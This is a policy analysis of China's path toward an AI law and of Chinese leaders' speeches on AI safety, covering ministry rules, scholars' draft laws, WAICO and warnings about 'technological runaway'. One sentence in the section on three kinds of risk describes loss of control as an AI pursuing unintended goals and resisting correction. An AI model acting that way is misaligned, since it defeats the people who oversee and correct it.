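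The Party's cyberspace commission also called for AI legislation on October 23. Its informatization plan for 2026–2030 lists AI among the subjects that need "basic" legislation (基础性立法), along with the digital economy, telecommunications, cybercrime and online abuse, according to Beijing News. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster "basic and comprehensive" legislation, which Wang said would draw on China's experience of governing AI and provide the main framework for a wider system of AI rules. The business magazine Caixin, which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

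The promises became firmer between March and November, and more bodies made them, but none of the officials gave a date or named a ministry to write the draft. The next State Council plan, probably due in spring 2027, will be a better test of progress than another press conference. If the plan lists the AI law among the bills due for submission and names a ministry responsible for it, the work has advanced.

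### What governs AI in the meantime

Under the 2017 Plan, China was to have AI laws by 2025, but it instead relies mostly on rules from the Cyberspace Administration and other ministries.

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File influential algorithms with the regulator; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Check users' identities; label content that could mislead the public |
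| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; assess and file public services that could influence opinion |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI-made content and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

These rules supplement general laws. The Civil Code covers harm to others, the Criminal Law covers crimes people commit with AI, and the Personal Information Protection Law limits what companies can do with people's data.

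In October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. It commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that the clause gives a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. The clause gives regulators a statute to cite, but it sets tasks for the state and doesn't specify what developers must do or what happens if they don't do it.

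Ministry rules also have legal limits. They can't create a new kind of permit, and without a higher law behind them they can impose only warnings and modest fines. To require companies to get a licence before they train or release a dangerous system, the government would need a statute or a State Council regulation.

### What the scholars' drafts propose

Legal scholars have written several complete drafts of an AI law. None has legal standing, but they show which choices the official drafters face. The drafts differ most clearly on permits.

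A CASS research group published its Model Law 1.0 in August 2023, and DigiChina hosts an English translation. The model law proposes a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Companies would need a permit for anything on the list and would only have to register the rest. The second version, from April 2024, draws this division more sharply to spare ordinary AI companies heavy compliance costs, according to *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin Gump.

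Scholars from seven law schools published a rival draft in March 2024, which the same firm summarised in *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024). Instead of a negative list, the draft has a class of "critical AI", which includes systems in essential infrastructure and very large foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on). Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties, such as regular risk assessments. A company could therefore release a powerful model without a permit, but it would have to keep checking the model afterwards.

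The CASS approach gives regulators more power to stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, but it depends on officials putting the right things on the list and updating it quickly. The seven schools' approach is easier on companies but relies more on their own assessments. Both are closer to China's current practice than they look, since the filing process for public chatbots can already work much like a permit.

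Caixin reported another draft, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026. It came three years after the first CASS draft, which suggests that the scholars still regard the main questions as open.

### The case for waiting

At a Beijing conference in July 2024, Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's legislative affairs commission, made the fullest official case for not rushing an AI law. According to an account of the speech published by Geopolitechs, Wang accepted that AI carries risks but called "not developing" the greatest insecurity of all. Wang warned against exaggerating the risks, because too much concern for safety could slow AI's development and cause China to lose its place in the competition between major powers.

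Wang also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a self-propelled vehicle, as a warning that early regulation can harm an industry. The example shows that a bad statute can do damage, but it is a weaker argument against having any statute, because AI companies in China already face regulatory burdens without one.

Wang proposed that courts and legislators first extend existing law to new problems, such as the use of copyrighted works to train models. Local governments or the State Council would then make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars. Legislators would deal with urgent problems through short, narrow laws, a method officials call "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵). A general law would come later and cover questions common to all uses of AI. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not pass one for at least two or three years,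 and the forecast has held up so far.

Zhi gave a similar account two years later, saying that legislators need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work in practice before they write a comprehensive law. If they start too early, Zhi argued, they will try to cover everything and end up with vague principles. Meanwhile, they can learn from court cases and local experiments.

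Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, was less specific. Xu told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese edition of the Global Times, that AI legislation is a global problem and that legislators have to balance regulating and safeguarding.

### The case for acting now

Experts told the Global Times in 2023 that an AI law was urgent because the industry was growing so fast. The NPC delegates who keep proposing one presumably agree. Three years later, the technology is far more capable, and the NDRC now also links the law to AI's effects on employment.

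The most useful arguments for a law come from people who also see reasons to wait. Zhi lists questions the ministry rules leave open: who owns data and can profit from it, how companies may lawfully use training data, and how developers, providers and users should share liability for harm. Zhi thinks legislators should work on these over the next three to five years and, when the time is right, raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level, which would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

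Wang's speech also contains a reason for a general law. Different uses of AI have different requirements for risk classes, qualifications and liability, so someone has to make the rules fit together. This gets harder as ministries write more rules for specific uses. A company that sells one model to hospitals, banks and carmakers could face three sets of duties, and a general law could at least settle the definitions common to all three.

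The speed of the technology is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, since legislators may take years to change them. It is a much weaker reason to leave liability unclear, because courts have to decide who pays for an accident whichever model caused it. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, proposes a similar approach, telling Legal Daily that the law should concentrate on a top-level framework setting out which values and rights everyone in the industry must take into account, which bodies decide which questions, and by what procedures. Regulators could then change the technical rules without going back to the legislature. Wang Ruomeng's "beams and pillars" seem closer to this kind of law than to a detailed code.

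## What have premiers and vice-premiers said about AI safety?

China's premiers and vice-premiers mostly talk about AI as a source of growth. The dangers Li Keqiang named as premier were lost jobs and unequal gains. Since January 2024, Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang have also said that people must keep control of the technology. They first gave this warning in answers to questions, and by 2026 it was in their prepared speeches.

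### The Li Keqiang years

On June 27, 2017, three weeks before the State Council issued the 2017 Plan, Li Keqiang opened the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, known as Summer Davos. Li said the new industrial revolution brought more opportunities than challenges, but that countries had to face problems such as robots taking people's jobs, according to People's Daily Online (2017). Osamu Tanaka's Japanese summary of the speech, based on a Xinhua report, also lists the problems of unequal gains, damage to traditional industries and a wider gap between returns to capital and labour. Li wanted "inclusive and prudent" supervision to help new industries grow, a phrase the State Council used again in the AI+ Opinions eight years later.

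His vice-premiers said little about AI's risks in public. Liu He, then in charge of science, spoke at the first World AI Conference in Shanghai that September. Reuters reported that he called new technologies a double-edged sword and asked countries to respond to them together. His predecessor, Liu Yandong, seems to have made no notable remark on the subject.

Xi Jinping was more specific than either of them. His letter to the 2018 conference listed law, security, employment, ethics and governance as fields in which AI raised new issues, according to China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018). Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, read the letter to the audience (Dahe.cn, 2018).

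### Davos, Paris and Shanghai, 2024–2025

Li Qiang gave his first prominent warning about AI as premier in Davos on January 16, 2024. He said that humans must control machines, not the other way round, and that AI development needed a red line that nobody crosses, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). Neither remark is in his prepared address, which the World Economic Forum published as *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024). The address lists AI among several new technologies that Chinese companies are adopting faster, and Li's only complaint about technology in it is that countries use it "to restrict or contain the development of other countries". He probably made the remarks on control in the question-and-answer session that Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) mentions.

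That July, Li opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He began by recalling Xi's 2018 letter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) begins with his offer to work with other countries so that AI serves development and human well-being.

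Ding Xuexiang went to Davos a year after Li, and he too gave his warning about AI in answer to a question. His prepared address of January 21, 2025, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), presents AI as an opportunity, and the only concern it raises is that poor countries will fall behind. Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder, then asked him about AI. Ding compared it to driving on a motorway, where a driver would "not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without a working brake, according to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025).

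Ding also called disorderly competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He said China would not engage in "excessive international competition", and he wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making AI rules, citing the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. He also said China already had robust regulatory systems and was confident of managing AI well. The danger he described was mainly that countries would fail to cooperate, and he did not suggest that Chinese developers should slow down.

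Three weeks later, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris as Xi's special representative. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Zhang offered to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements", but it mentions no particular danger. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not.

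On July 26, 2025, Li Qiang returned to the World AI Conference and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Reuters reported that he called global AI governance fragmented and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He also complained about a shortage of chips and limits on the exchange of talent. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to allied countries, so Li was offering other governments an alternative.

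### "Technological runaway" at Summer Davos

Li Qiang included the warning in a prepared speech in Dalian on June 24, 2026. He said that technology was advancing at unprecedented speed, but that its "uncontrollability" (不可控性) had also risen markedly. The risks of technology getting out of control and of ethical failures had become more prominent, he said, and the consequences could well be serious if governance did not keep up. Xinhua's *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) translates the first of these risks as "technological runaway".

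The warning comes in the third and last part of a long speech, which Xinhua published in full in Chinese. Li first covers the state of the economy, including the "explosive" growth of AI, and then explains why Chinese innovation succeeds. Immediately after the warning, he complains about "technology blockades". He then makes two proposals, joint innovation first and joint governance second.

The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, could make Li's warning seem stronger to foreign readers than it was. It says he warned of humanity "losing control" if governments delay regulation, and it lists labour disruption among the risks. In Dalian, Li did not mention job losses, and he spoke of technology getting out of control without saying how that might happen.

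### From Li's proposal to Xi's organisation

The organisation Li had proposed came into being a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental body based in the city, according to ECNS's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026).

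Xi announced the creation of WAICO at the conference the next day, in the opening address that Li had given in the two previous years. He presented it as China's answer to the needs of the Global South. According to Xinhua, he also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. These offers are useful but have little to do with controlling dangerous systems. Ding's 2025 comparison with nuclear safety had suggested something closer to international supervision.

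On November 6 the NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement, at the same session that removed Li Lecheng as industry minister (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Ratification came less than four months after the signing, whereas the AI law has been under discussion since 2023. Although WAICO needed other governments' consent, it was probably easier to approve because it put no new duties on Chinese AI companies.

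Xi's appearance may have been a matter of protocol. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general also spoke, and a head of state is the natural host for such guests and for the launch of a treaty body. But it also fits an older pattern. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 came before all of Li Qiang's speeches described here, and Zhang went to Paris as Xi's representative, not the premier's. Li could propose an organisation in public, but he and his deputies were presenting an international AI policy that was already Xi's.

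Their later speeches follow Xi's closely and make their points in almost the same order. Ding made four points about AI on September 3 at the Eastern Economic Forum, a Russian government conference in Vladivostok, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. Li made four proposals on November 3 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen.

| Speaker | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
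| Xi, July 17 | Openness and innovation | Awareness of risk, control | Inclusiveness, exchange between civilisations | Solidarity, global governance |
| Ding, September 3 | Development | Safety | Shared benefits | Joint governance |
| Li, November 3 | Innovation and wide use | Trustworthy, controllable technology | Shared benefits | Dialogue, multilateral rules |

Ding's second point was that it was crucial to keep AI under human control at all times and to prevent its abuse and malicious use. He was less specific on October 13, when he met advisers to Tsinghua University's business school, including their chairman, Tim Cook. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he spoke of the need to develop, apply and govern AI, and invited the advisers to support WAICO.

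### The Wuzhen speech

Li's speech in Wuzhen contains the longest discussion of AI risk in any of these texts, although its official subject was the internet. In Xinhua's full Chinese version, he says that the internet has reached a crossroads between putting technology first and putting people first, and that many people worry innovation could get out of control. He then sets out four concerns.

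The first is the relationship between humans and machines. Li said that machines are replacing people in many activities and that some people fear machines will manipulate them. One new challenge was therefore "how to ensure that technology always remains under human control" (如何确保技术始终处于人类控制之下). He said that people must stay in charge however humanlike AI becomes, and that machines must remain trusted tools that help people find better work.

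His second concern was the ethics of algorithms. Li said that software designed only for efficiency can leave ordinary workers "trapped in the system", a phrase that echoes the title of a well-known Chinese magazine article from 2020 about food-delivery riders. He also criticised companies that use data to charge loyal customers more, biased algorithms that deepen social divisions, and feeds that show people only what they already believe.

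Li named several security problems: cyberattacks, data theft, deepfakes, disinformation, model "hallucinations" and data "poisoning" (tampering with the data a model learns from). Smart power grids, homes and factories make these problems more dangerous, because an online failure can now cause physical damage.

His last concern was inequality. More than two billion people still have no internet access, and countries differ widely in their models, data, computing power and networks. Li warned that these differences could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and between rich and poor people, until it became a lasting rift.

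These concerns correspond to four questions Xi had asked in Shanghai in July: how people can get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how to handle ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit while the divide grows. Li raised them in the same order, except that he swapped the middle two. His examples are more concrete than Xi's, especially those about workers and consumers, but he probably did not choose the subjects himself.

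The four proposals are much less detailed than the concerns. Li first called for more innovation, open-source technology and large-scale use. His second proposal was about security. He said that the faster innovation goes, the more tightly people must hold the "reins of safety" (安全缰绳). He wanted countries to work together to stop technology from getting out of control or being abused, but also to oppose stretching the concept of national security and building a "digital iron curtain". Third, he proposed helping developing countries with infrastructure and skills, and fourth, he called for more dialogue on internet governance. He set no limit on what an AI system may do and announced no new duty for Chinese developers.

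An earlier passage in the speech is also in tension with the warning about control. Li said that the internet is beginning to be able to learn, decide, act and evolve by itself as more models and agents connect to it. He presented this as a powerful force for the progress of civilisation, though many AI safety researchers would count it among the main reasons for worry.

### Three different risks

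A promise of *anquan* (safety or security) could refer to at least three different kinds of danger: people losing control of AI, people misusing it, and threats to the state or restrictions imposed by foreign governments.

| Speech | Loss of control | Misuse by people | The state and foreign restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Davos, 2024 | Humans must control machines | – | Technology used to contain other countries |
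| Ding, Davos, 2025 | A car needs brakes | – | Disorderly competition between countries |
| Li, Dalian, 2026 | "Technological runaway" | – | "Technology blockades" |
| Ding, Vladivostok, 2026 | AI must stay under human control | Abuse and malicious use | – |
| Li, Wuzhen, 2026 | Technology must stay under human control | Cyberattacks, deepfakes, unfair pricing | "Digital iron curtain", stretched idea of national security |

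Loss of control is the vaguest of the three. Safety researchers usually use the term to mean that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. Li's passage in Wuzhen is broad enough to include that, but most of it is about people losing their jobs, independence or human qualities. "Controllable" (可控) has another meaning in Chinese industrial policy, where it often describes technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

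Li gave more concrete examples of misuse, mostly familiar ones from the internet. He did not mention criminals using AI to make biological weapons, for instance, in either Dalian or Wuzhen. His complaints about foreign restrictions were aimed mainly at the United States, although he did not name it. They were also somewhat one-sided, since China's own official concept of national security covers about twenty fields, including AI.

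### Real concern or diplomacy?

Matt Sheehan, the American analyst who studied the effects of the 2017 Plan, argued in 2024 that Chinese views on AI safety were changing quickly. He saw concern about severe risks spreading from scientists to the political leadership, and pointed to a July 2024 Party decision that called for a system to oversee AI safety. In *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025), Trivium China took Ding's appearance more as positioning, with the unspoken message that China is not the US.

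The wording gives Sheehan's view some support. Li Keqiang and Li Qiang spoke at the same forum in the same city nine years apart, and the danger they described changed from robots taking jobs to technology getting out of control. The shift from answers to prepared texts also matters, because officials normally vet every line of a premier's speech. Xinhua's English report, *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), leaves out the Wuzhen line about human control but keeps the "digital iron curtain". This suggests the line wasn't meant mainly for foreigners, since Xinhua would probably have included it if it were. The evidence is weak, though, because the roughly 1,800 participants at the opening included representatives of the UN and of global internet companies.

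The diplomatic reading also has plenty of support. The speakers chose international audiences for almost all of these remarks, and Li's warnings usually came with a complaint about foreign restrictions. At home, the official summary of the State Council's meeting on AI, held five days after the Dalian speech, barely mentioned safety, though the October meeting gave it more weight.

Growth comes before safety in every list, from Zhang's in Paris to Li's in Wuzhen, though the speakers may still consider safety important. In Ding's comparison, the brake allows the driver to accelerate, so a government could want safety because it wants growth. The comparison would mean more if officials had said when they would use the brake. Li came closest with his red line in 2024, but he did not return to it in Dalian or Wuzhen, where he had a prepared text and could have explained where the line lies.

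Both readings are probably partly right. Chinese leaders now take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough to put it in their most carefully prepared speeches, and they have also used it to argue against American restrictions. It is harder to tell how much the risk worries Li or Ding personally, because both were largely repeating Xi.
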